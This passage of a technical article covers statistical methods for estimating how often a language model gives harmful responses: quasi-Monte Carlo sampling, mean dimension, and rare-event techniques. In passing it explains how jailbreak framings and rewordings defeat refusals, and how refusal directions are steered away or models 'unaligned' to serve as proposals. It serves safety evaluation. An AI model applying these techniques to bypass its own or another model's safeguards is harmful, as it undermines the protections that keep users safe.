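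6 × 0.82 × 0.18 + 7 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 1.40.

The standard error of the harm rate is √1.40/1,024, or 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for random sampling, which gives a variance ratio of about 14. A scrambled Sobol' sample also has exactly one point in each of these cells, and it balances boxes of other shapes too.

### How the gain shrinks with dimension

The same reasoning shows what happens with more coordinates. In d dimensions, n equal cells have sides of length n^(−1/d), and a boundary of ordinary shape crosses about n^(1−1/d) of them. Each crossed cell adds at most ¼ to the variance of the count. Dividing by n² gives a variance for the estimated harm rate of order

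n^(−1−1/d).

Random sampling has a variance of order 1/n, so the variance ratio is of order n^(1/d).

Zhijian He and Xiaoqun Wang proved in 2015 that scrambled nets achieve this rate for yes-or-no functions, as He (2020) recounts in *Sensitivity estimation of conditional value at risk using randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*. Their result requires the boundary of the harmful region to have a finite surface area, meaning that the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, divided by the layer's thickness, approaches a finite limit as the layer gets thinner. Every convex region meets this condition, and so does any region whose boundary is locally the graph of a function with limited slope, but a region with endlessly fine folds might not.

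Some evaluators weight each harmful response by its severity, so the integrand is a verdict multiplied by a varying score. He and Wang gave a weaker rate for this case, about n^(−1−1/(2d−1)). Liu (2024), in *Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo and Owen's Boundary Growth Condition*, improved it to n^(−1−1/d), up to powers of log n, for scores that are bounded and vary smoothly. With five dimensions and 1,024 prompts, this raises the implied variance ratio from about 2.2 to 4.

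Liu's proof approximates the harmful region with a staircase of small cubes with sides of length 1/r. The staircase is a union of about r^(d−1) boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and with scrambled nets it contributes a variance of at most order r^(d−1)/n². The gap between the staircase and the true boundary has a volume of about 1/r and adds a variance of at most order 1/(rn). Smaller cubes shrink the gap but require more boxes. The two bounds are equal when r = n^(1/d), which gives the rate above.

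Ignoring constants and logarithms, the implied variance ratios are:

| Dimensions, d | Ratio with 1,024 prompts | Ratio with 16,384 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| 768 | 1.009 | 1.013 |

With ten dimensions, 1,024 cells divide each coordinate into only two parts, so the boundary can cross most of the cells. With 768 dimensions, a common length for text embeddings, even 16 times as many prompts make almost no difference. The constants also affect the ratio, which was 14 instead of 32 for the triangle, partly because a small region has a lot of boundary for its size.

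Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo beat random sampling in all of He's simulations of financial risk, but its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Liu measured the variance for a ball-shaped region in two, three and five dimensions and found that it fell at close to the predicted rates.

#### Which coordinates count

A coordinate doesn't count toward d if the boundary along it is parallel to the axes. Liu tested regions in four, five and seven dimensions that restricted two coordinates to their upper halves and had a curved boundary in the other two, three and five. The variance fell about as fast as it did for a ball in two, three and five dimensions. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for Discontinuous Integrands* (He, 2017) shows that the typical error shrinks almost as fast as 1/n if every boundary is parallel to the axes.

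This favors templates like the five-factor one, in which only length varies continuously. For each of the 108 combinations of categories, the harmful lengths form one or more intervals, so the harmful region is a set of boxes. Diagonal boundaries appear only when at least two continuous coordinates jointly determine harm, as they would with an embedding.

But a large number of boxes can cancel the advantage, because Liu's bound on the variance grows in proportion to the number of boxes. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the bound for M boxes is M/n², while random sampling at a 2% harm rate has a variance of 0.0196/n. With 1,024 prompts, the bound is smaller only if there are fewer than about 20 boxes. This condition holds if a model fails on a few broad kinds of prompt, but may not if it fails on dozens of unrelated combinations of features.

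### Splitting harm by groups of features

In the table by dimension, every coordinate counts equally. Many functions of hundreds of variables depend mostly on a few of them, or on each one separately, and quasi-Monte Carlo can be much more accurate for such functions.

The standard way to measure this is the analysis of variance (ANOVA) decomposition, which splits a function into pieces that depend on different groups of coordinates. The first piece is the overall average, μ. The main effect of a coordinate is the average of the function with that coordinate fixed, minus μ. The joint effect of two coordinates is the average with both fixed, minus μ and both main effects. Larger groups follow the same pattern. When the coordinates are independent, the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the function.

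Take a test with four equally common kinds of prompt, which concern either fraud or another topic and are either polite or hostile. The harm rate is 2% in every row below, but the causes of harm differ:

| Cause of harm | Polite, other topic | Polite, fraud | Hostile, other topic | Hostile, fraud | Share of variance: topic, tone, joint | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
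| Tone alone | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 |
| Each adds its own risk | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1 |
| Only both together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.33 |
| Exactly one of the two | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2 |

In the fourth row, fraud prompts have an average harm probability of 4%. The overall average is 2%, so the main effect of fraud is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. The main effect of hostility is also 2 points. For hostile fraud prompts, adding both main effects to the overall average gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6%, but the actual probability is 8%, so the joint effect is 2 points. For each kind of prompt, all three effects are either plus or minus 2 points, so each accounts for a third of the variance.

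Mean dimension is the average size of the groups, weighted by how much variance each explains:

ν = Σ |u| σ_u² / σ²,

where |u| is the number of coordinates in group u, σ_u² is the variance of its piece, and σ² is the total. A function with only main effects is additive and has a mean dimension of 1.

Effective dimension instead uses a cutoff, usually 99% of the variance. In the superposition sense, it is the smallest r for which effects involving at most r coordinates at a time explain that share. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest r for which the first r coordinates explain that share through their individual effects and their interactions with each other. A function that sums small contributions from 100 coordinates has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense but close to 100 in the truncation sense.

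These measures matter because the error of a quasi-Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of its errors on the pieces. With scrambled points these errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Sobol' points are spread almost perfectly evenly along each coordinate, so they estimate main effects very accurately. They usually estimate the effects of small groups of coordinates well too. Large groups cause little error only if they explain little of the variance.

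#### The 360-variable mortgage problem

Quasi-Monte Carlo's success on 360-variable financial problems in 1995 was a surprise. Researchers had widely believed that it was unsuitable for more than about ten dimensions, according to Chen, Jiang and Kirk (2025) in *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy*. The original functions were proprietary, so in 1997 Russel Caflisch, William Morokoff and Owen built similar ones that valued securities backed by 30-year mortgages, using one random variable per month.

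Main effects explained about 99.96% of the variance of one of these functions. The 360-dimensional problem was therefore almost a sum of 360 one-dimensional problems, and the points were evenly spread in each dimension. If this spread had removed only the main effects' share of the variance, the variance of the estimate would still have fallen by a factor of 1/0.0004 = 2,500. The team also made a harder version that was 94.1% additive, for which the same calculation gives a factor of 17.

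### Is harm nearly additive?

A neural network with many inputs can have a low mean dimension. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension, with an application to neural net classification* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) studied a network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy on new images. Its second-to-last step gives each of the ten digits a score. The mean dimensions of these scores ranged from 1.35 to 1.92, so most of the variance came from pixels acting alone or in very small groups.

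The network's last step turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling them to add up to 1. Exponentiating turns sums into products, which creates joint effects. When Hoyt and Owen drew pixel values from images of a single digit, the mean dimensions of the probabilities ranged from about 2.8 to 36. They had to draw each pixel independently, so the resulting images don't look much like real handwriting.

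A harm verdict is more like the probabilities than the scores because it applies a cutoff. In the triangle example, the score x₁ + x₂ is additive. But if the model fails only when the score exceeds 1.8, main effects explain 23% of the verdict's variance, and the verdict's mean dimension is 1.77. With a cutoff of 1, which gives a harm rate of 50%, main effects would explain 67%. A low harm rate therefore makes the verdict less additive, even if the score doesn't change.

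The same thing happens when harm requires several features at once. Suppose the model fails exactly when k independent, equally common features are all present. If a share q of prompts has each feature, Hoyt and Owen's formula for products gives a mean dimension of k(1 − q)/(1 − q^k). At a harm rate of 2%, the results are:

| Features required | Share of prompts with each feature | Variance from main effects | Mean dimension |
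|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 25% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 27% | 16% | 2.23 |
| 5 | 46% | 12% | 2.77 |
| 10 | 68% | 10% | 3.30 |

None of these resembles the mortgage problem, except when a single feature causes all the harm. An even spread of prompts that removed only the main effects would reduce the variance by a quarter when harm requires two features and by a tenth when it requires ten.

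Quasi-Monte Carlo can produce a large gain even when main effects explain little of the variance. For example, when the model fails only on hostile fraud requests in Hindi, main effects explain 16% of the variance, but scrambled Sobol' points estimate the harm rate without error because they balance the three relevant coordinates jointly. Mean dimension is most informative when it is high, because 1,024 points can't balance many features jointly.

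Refusals may well involve many joint effects. A jailbreak typically puts a request that the model would refuse inside a framing, such as a story or a role, that would be harmless with a different request. Neither part is enough to cause harm alone, so the harm is a joint effect. Exact wording may matter too. If small rewordings often flip a refusal, the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts has many folds, and an evaluator can infer little about one prompt from its neighbors in an embedding.

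Training also affects mean dimension. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) measured the mean dimension of networks on random two-valued inputs. It peaked when a network was just large enough to fit its training data, then declined as the network grew. Networks that better resisted adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause mistakes) had lower mean dimensions. Safety training that makes refusals more consistent might also lower the mean dimension of a language model, but neither study tested one. An evaluator can't assume that a mean dimension measured on one model applies to the next.

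### Making harm easier to average

#### Repeated responses and graded scores

The harm probability h(x) may change gradually even though each verdict is 0 or 1. If responses are independent, the error from the choice of prompts already depends on h(x) and not on the individual verdicts. Averaging several responses to each prompt therefore reduces only the response variance and doesn't make the integrand smoother.

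A judge that grades harm from 0 to 10 can give a smoother integrand, but the average grade isn't the harm rate. Many mildly bad responses and a few disastrous ones can have the same average. If the true average grade is known, the evaluator could use the grade as a control variate, correcting the estimated harm rate based on the error in the estimated average grade. According to Owen, this often helps little with quasi-Monte Carlo. Evenly spread prompts may already estimate the average grade so well that its error is too small to provide much correction.

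#### Integrating out one coordinate

Another remedy is to average over one coordinate exactly before sampling the others. In the triangle example, for a given x₁, the share of tones that cause harm is 0 up to x₁ = 0.8 and x₁ − 0.8 above it. This function has no jump, and its variance is 0.0023 instead of 0.0196, so even random sampling would need only about a ninth as many points for the same standard error. With 1,024 scrambled points, the standard error would be about 0.0004 percentage points.

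Yu and Wang (2026) explain in *Importance Sampling and Active Subspace in Quasi-Monte Carlo* that this removes the coordinate's main effect and every joint effect that includes it. The best choice is therefore usually the coordinate whose main and joint effects together account for the most variance, though how much choosing it smooths the function also matters.

The exact average is hard to find. *An integrated quasi-Monte Carlo method for handling high dimensional problems* (He and Wang, 2019) describes a related method that requires a function to be nonzero exactly when one coordinate lies between two limits set by the other coordinates. Many financial contracts have this form, and their formulas give the limits.

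A language model has no such formula. If greater hostility could only make harm more likely, testing each request five times instead of once could locate the point where harm begins to within 1/32, but one unusual response could send the search in the wrong direction. The main exception is the response coordinate, u. If the judge can decide from the first token, an evaluator can integrate u out exactly.

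#### Choosing and ordering the coordinates

An evaluator can also choose coordinates that make the boundary parallel to an axis. He and Wang describe earlier methods that do this for financial problems by rotating the coordinates. In the triangle example, the evaluator could rank prompts by x₁ + x₂ and use the rank as the first coordinate. The harmful prompts would then be the top 2% of the ranking, and the standard error with 1,024 points would be at most 0.05 percentage points.

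For real prompts, a small classifier could predict how likely each prompt in a pool is to cause harm, and the evaluator could sort the pool by its predictions. Wrong predictions wouldn't bias the estimate, but the gain depends on how well the classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The last remedy is to assign the most important factors to the first coordinates, which many constructions spread most evenly. The reordering itself takes no extra effort, but the evaluator has to know which factors matter. In finance, drawing the endpoint of a random path first usually helps. But Yu and Wang cite a warning that it can make the estimate worse for contracts that pay either a fixed amount or nothing, because the ordering ignores what determines the payoff. They also show that methods that use a function's slope to find important directions can fail when the relevant event rarely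 appears in the sample. Such methods are especially unsuitable for harm verdicts, because the slope of a verdict is zero everywhere except at the boundary between harmful and harmless.

### A pilot test

#### Changing one factor at a time

The evaluator can estimate mean dimension without calculating any of the ANOVA pieces. The method is to test a random prompt, redraw one coordinate, test the new prompt, and record whether the verdict flips. For verdicts that don't vary between responses,

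ν = Σⱼ Fⱼ / (2μ(1 − μ)),

where Fⱼ is the share of redraws of coordinate j that flip the verdict. When only hostile fraud requests in Hindi cause harm, redrawing the topic or the language flips 2.9% of verdicts, redrawing the tone flips 2.7%, and redrawing the persona or length flips none. The formula gives ν = 2.2, and the separate shares show which three factors should come first.

The method requires independent inputs. The coordinates of the cube are always independent, so redrawing a coordinate rather than a factor works even when factors depend on each other. If tone depends on topic, redrawing the topic coordinate may also change the tone.

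Hoyt and Owen compare three ways to organize the tests. For N redraws of each of s coordinates, they are:

| Design | Tests required | With s = 5 and N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A new pair of prompts for every redraw | 2Ns | 2,000 |
| One baseline prompt, with each coordinate changed in turn | N(s + 1) | 1,200 |
| A chain in which each prompt differs from the last in one coordinate | Ns + 1 | 1,001 |

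In the digit experiments, the version of the chain that restarts after each round was the most efficient. Using new pairs requires the most evaluations but can still be best when harm requires several features at once. With a shared baseline, one harmful prompt affects the flip counts for every coordinate, which makes their total more variable.

With a harm rate of 2%, all three designs give rough results. In the Hindi example, 200 redraws of the topic would produce about six flips. The pilot is more useful on a distribution with more frequent harm, such as a set of difficult prompts, though different factors may matter there than under P.

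If responses are random, a verdict can flip even when the redrawn coordinate has no effect. The evaluator should therefore also test some prompts twice unchanged, subtract the share of these repeats that disagree from every Fⱼ, and replace μ(1 − μ) with the variance across prompts of the probability of harm. The correction can be large. If 4% of prompts cause harm half the time and the rest never do, repeats disagree on 2% of prompts. With five coordinates, this alone would add about 2.6 to the uncorrected mean dimension.

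#### Comparing replicates

A more direct test is the one Owen recommends: run a few scrambled sets, by default ten, and see how much their estimates differ. There is no need for a separate random sample, because each scrambled point has the same distribution as a random one. The pooled verdicts therefore show what the variance of random sampling would be. With n prompts per replicate, the estimated variance ratio is

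[μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n] / S²,

where S² is the variance of the replicates' estimates.

For example, ten sets of 128 prompts might produce 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 harmful responses. The harm rate is then 26/1,280, or 2.0%. The variance of the counts is 0.49, while counts from random sets of 128 prompts would have a variance of 2.55, so the estimated variance ratio is 5.2. The standard error of the average is 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for 1,280 random prompts.

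Ten replicates can't determine the ratio precisely. If their estimates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.30 to 2.1 times the estimated ratio, or from 1.6 to 11 here. An estimated ratio below about 3.3 is consistent with no gain. Owen also warns that with the matrix scramble, which takes less computation, the estimates can have rare extreme values that a few replicates will probably miss, so the measured gain tends to be too high.

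The ratio can also change with the size of the sets. The theory for a fixed boundary suggests that it grows like n^(1/d), but Owen notes that the actual rate may be impossible to predict before running the test. An evaluator who plans to use sets of 1,024 could repeat the pilot with sets of 256 to see whether the ratio is growing.

All these prompts can count toward the final estimate, so comparing replicates requires no extra prompts in a test that would use scrambled points anyway. If the ratio is near 1, the evaluator could try another map, such as a different order of factors or a pool sorted by predicted harm. The evaluator should then measure the chosen map's ratio again with new seeds, because if several maps are equally good, the one with the highest measured ratio probably came out ahead by chance.

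## Estimating harms that are very rare

The large gains from even spacing all came from tests that find several harmful responses, but many serious harms are too rare for that. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). A test with 1,024 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a behavior.

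### Fewer than one expected harmful response

Let p be the harm rate, so that a test with n prompts finds np harmful responses on average. When np is below 1 and harm fills a single interval, the earlier formula for the shifted grid gives a variance ratio of

(1 − p)/(1 − np).

If the harm rate p is 1 in 10,000 and the number of prompts n is 1,024, np is about 0.10 and the variance with random prompts is 1.11 times the variance with evenly spaced ones. The evenly spaced prompts are therefore as precise as about 1,140 random ones, but the standard error is still three times the harm rate.

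No other way of spacing the prompts can do better. Let K be the number of harmful responses. As long as each prompt, taken alone, follows P, the average of K is np, however the prompts depend on one another. K is a whole number, so K² is at least K, and

Var(K) = E[K²] − (np)² ≥ np(1 − np).

For independent prompts, Var(K) is np(1 − p), so the variance ratio can't exceed the ratio given above. The same limit applies to Sobol' points, stratified samples and evenly spread responses.

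With n prompts and a harm rate of p, the chance of finding at least one harmful response is at most min(1, np), because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Pass@k has the same ceiling in *QuasiMoTTo*. With independent prompts, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the example, that is 9.7%, and perfect spacing could raise it only to 10.2%.

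For small p, the two limits depend only on np:

| Expected harmful responses, np | Highest variance ratio | Chance of finding harm, independent prompts | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59% | 90% |

Spacing prompts evenly can make a real difference only as the number of prompts times the harm rate approaches 1, which takes about 10,000 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator would need about a million random prompts to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that harm rate. If harm filled a single interval, 50,000 evenly spaced prompts would be enough, but that is still a very large test. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023) gives an engineering example. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a simulation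 that takes ten minutes, the same relative accuracy requires about two years of computing.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose an evaluator runs ten scrambled sets of 1,024 prompts and none of them produces a harmful response. All ten estimates are zero, so their standard deviation is zero and the t interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bootstrap methods give the same interval because they can only resample zeros. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000, this result would still occur about one time in three, even when the spacing reaches the ceiling above. The estimates agree because each set is too small to be likely to include a prompt that produces a harmful response.

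If the harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. An evaluator who sees no harm can therefore report 3/n as a 95% upper limit. For 1,024 prompts, this limit is 0.29%. Supporting a claim that the harm rate is below one in a million takes about three million prompts with no harmful responses.

#### Does the 3/n limit hold for evenly spread points?

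The 3/n limit is valid for any method whose chance of finding no harm is at most (1 − p)^n. Spacing the samples evenly often lowers this chance, which would make the limit conservative, but can also raise it.

When a test finds no harm, a shifted grid of n points can give a tighter or a much looser limit on the harm rate p than independent sampling. If harm fills one interval, the grid misses it with probability 1 − np, so finding no harm rules out harm rates above 0.95/n at 95% confidence, about a third of the usual limit from independent sampling. But if the harmful prompts sit at the same place in every step of the grid, either all the points are harmful or none are. The chance of finding no harm is then 1 − p, so the test rules out only harm rates above 95%. An evaluator who has seen no harmful responses cannot tell from the data which case is closer to the truth.

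For scrambled points, the gain coefficient Γ gives a guarantee. The variance of K is at most Γnp(1 − p), and for any count, the chance of zero is at most Var(K)/E[K²]. Together these give

chance of no harm ≤ 1 / (1 + np/(Γ(1 − p))).

The bound on the chance of missing the harm falls below 5% when p/(1 − p) exceeds 19Γ/n. For Faure points, whose Γ is at most 2.718, this threshold is about 52/n. For Sobol' points in ten dimensions, the bound is nearly useless. The true chance of missing the harm may be much lower than these bounds, but proving that would require some knowledge of where the harm lies.

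The 3/n limit also holds for stratified sampling. Suppose the evaluator divides P into n equally likely groups and draws one prompt independently from each. If the groups have harm rates p₁, …, pₙ with average p, the chance of finding no harm is (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). For a given average, this product is largest when all the rates are equal, so it never exceeds (1 − p)^n. The limit also holds for the design in the section on prompt pools, which draws two random prompts from each of 512 groups, but there it applies to the harm rate of the pool.

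| Prompts, none of them harmful | Assumption about harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 independent prompts | none | 0.29% |
| One random prompt from each of 1,024 equal groups | none | 0.29% |
| Shifted grid of 1,024 points | fills a single interval | 0.09% |
| Shifted grid of 1,024 points | none | 95% |
| 1,331 scrambled Faure points, ten coordinates | none | 3.7% |
| 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points, ten coordinates | none | 90% or more |

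An evaluator who expects to find no harm should therefore use independent or stratified prompts. This loses little precision, since even spacing could reduce the variance by only about 11% in the example. An evaluator who has already run independently randomized sets of evenly spread prompts can treat each set as one trial. If ten sets produce no harm, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 26% of such sets would contain any. The harm rate per prompt can't exceed that share, so it is also at most 26%, which is a very weak limit for 10,240 prompts.

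A statistical model of how harm varies between prompts could give a tighter limit. Sorokin and Rao do this for engineering failures with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a simulation's output at untested inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Their intervals are valid if the model is right. Applying this approach to harm verdicts would require assuming that untested prompts resemble the tested ones in a known way, which is hard to check when every verdict so far is harmless.

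### Rare outputs on random prompts

Other methods estimate rare harms by changing what the evaluator samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem in which they could check their estimates. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and always took the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. The prompts were random strings of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. For each distribution and model, they estimated how often the model would output a particular token.

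Running about four billion random prompts in each case gave the true probabilities. The targets chosen from these results had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method could make only 65,536 model calls. With that budget, random sampling almost always estimates the probability as zero.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, Q, under which the target is more common, and multiplies each verdict by the weight P(x)/Q(x), as in the correction for a learned map. Wu and Hilton built Q by using the model's gradients to find tokens that made the target more likely. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton's best version of this method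 splits each of n activations into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations, assuming that the parts are independent.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but it works only if the search finds prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

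This setup averages over prompts, as a harm rate does. But it requires a formula for the probability of every prompt, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic because a developer worried about a specific token could filter it out.

### Importance sampling over responses

Most later work fixes one prompt and estimates its harm probability, h(x). Angell and colleagues sample responses from a proposal model, a copy of the tested model altered to make harmful answers more likely. To build it, they take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the activations while the model writes. They then multiply each harmful verdict by the response's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

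Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it makes the steered model less like the original and so makes the weights more variable. To limit this, the team mixed the original model's token probabilities into the steered model's, or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best steering strength, mixture and switching point. On five open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

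#### Why the gain isn't larger

In principle, importance sampling could be far more precise than ordinary sampling. Suppose h(x), the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal distribution makes every harmful response exactly 5,000 times as likely. On average, half of the samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. With 500 samples, the standard error is about 4.5% of h(x), compared with about 450% for ordinary sampling, so the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

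Now suppose a tenth of the harm takes a different form, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the original model but only 1 in a million under the proposal. Each response of this form then has a weight of 10. These rare, heavily weighted responses make the variance as large as that of ordinary sampling, but 500 samples have only a 0.05% chance of including one. In nearly every test, the evaluator would get an estimate about 10% too low, with a small standard error that does not reflect the missing harm.

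Long responses make the weights harder to control because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is off by 5% in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token response is off by a factor of about 130.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address both problems by training the proposal. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more likely, while penalizing changes that move its token probabilities too far from the original. The training needs no examples of the event, which are hard to collect when the event is rare. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on whether certain tokens appeared, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over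 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. That could be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. But a simple rule about tokens is much easier to specify than a judge's view of harm, so the gain may not carry over to estimates of harm.

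#### From one prompt to a harm rate

To estimate μ, the evaluator must average h(x) over prompts from P. The benefit of importance sampling over responses depends on how harm is distributed across those prompts. If every prompt has a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, a good estimate for a single prompt is enough. If instead one prompt in 5,000 has a harm probability of 1/2 and the others have none, the harm rate is the same, but the evaluator has to find the harmful prompts. A random sample of 1,024 has only about a 19% chance of containing at least one, however precisely the evaluator estimates h(x) for each prompt.

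Angell and colleagues found that harm probabilities can differ greatly between similar prompts. They had another model rewrite 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated harm probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the average over P.

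### Multilevel splitting

Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The evaluator chooses a score that rises as the event gets closer, and a series of levels L₁, …, L_k, with the last level marking the event itself. The probability of the event is then

P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_k | score ≥ L_{k−1}).

If a tenth of samples pass each level, nine levels are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. After each level, the method discards the samples that failed, copies those that passed, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the level.

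*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. Because moving gradually through text is difficult, the method moves through the model's final activations, using a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary prompts. It therefore averages over prompts only to the extent that the fitted distribution describes them. Errors in the tails of that distribution caused some of the method's worst underestimates.

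A later comparison that included splitting complicates Wu and Hilton's ranking. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. The formula also replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on two of the three models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate.

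#### Splitting partial responses

Liu and colleagues use a related method on the responses to a single prompt. They start many responses from the original model, pause them at regular intervals, and group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy texts in the groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drop some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

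Suppose that 96 of 100 unfinished responses look like refusals and four don't. The method could run 50 continuations of each kind, giving each continuation of an apparent refusal a weight of 0.96/50 and each of the others a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If five of the others end in harm, they add 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimated harm rate.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the texts, so a poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues group them by the model's internal activations, which can indicate early on whether a response will be safe. The method also doesn't need a proposal model, and the evaluator can reuse the same responses if the definition of harm changes, whereas a proposal model trained for the old definition might rarely produce the new kind of harm.

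Both methods need a useful signal before harm occurs, and a harm verdict of 0 or 1 doesn't provide one. The ideal score for an unfinished response is its probability of ending in harm, but as Yang and colleagues note, calculating that probability is the original problem again.

### Extrapolating from altered models

An evaluator can also measure harm rates on altered models, where harm is common, and extend the trend to the original. Pernice and Aranguri describe such a method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They started with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy already altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They blended the two models' scores for each next token to create a series of models between the unsafe copy and the original. Once the rate of harmful responses was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line along this series. If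 the rates at 70%, 80% and 90% of the way to the original were 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the line would predict 0.01% for the original.

The method was tested on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

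This test measured how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are, and the ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The comparison with importance sampling also used the unsafe copy directly as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. The largest uncertainty is whether the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern.

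They suggest applying the same procedure to a whole test, such as a red-teaming program run on many prompts, which would make it an estimate of μ. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it averages over | What it needs | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Random prompts | A formula for P and model gradients | The search finds no harmful prompts |
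| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Access to the model's weights | The proposal misses some forms of harm |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Access to the weights and a training signal | The same, or unstable weights on long responses |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Random prompts, through fitted activations | A score that rises toward the event | The fitted distribution has the wrong tails |
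| Splitting partial responses (Liu and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Ability to pause and copy responses | Early text gives little sign of later harm |
| Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Responses to one prompt | A less safe version of the model | The trend bends before the original model |

### Importance sampling with evenly spread points

Importance sampling can make a harm common enough in the sample for even spacing to help. The evaluator spreads points evenly over the cube, maps them to prompts from Q instead of P, and averages the weighted verdicts. This is easy with a template, because the evaluator can change Q just by changing the lengths of the intervals for each option.

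Suppose the model fails only on hostile requests about weapons in one uncommon language. Under P, 2% of prompts concern weapons, 5% are in that language and 10% are hostile, all independently, so the harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator suspects these three options and gives each a probability of 1/2 under Q. Harmful prompts then make up 1/8 of the sample, each with a weight of

(0.02/0.5) × (0.05/0.5) × (0.10/0.5) = 0.0008.

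With 1,024 prompts, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error, as a share of the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Random prompts from P | 310% |
| Random prompts from Q | 8% |
| Scrambled Sobol' points mapped to Q | 0 |

The Sobol' points give an exact answer because the harmful box now has a volume of 1/8, and the first three Sobol' coordinates put the right share of points in boxes of that size. Nearly all the improvement comes from Q, however, because the error that even spacing removes was already small.

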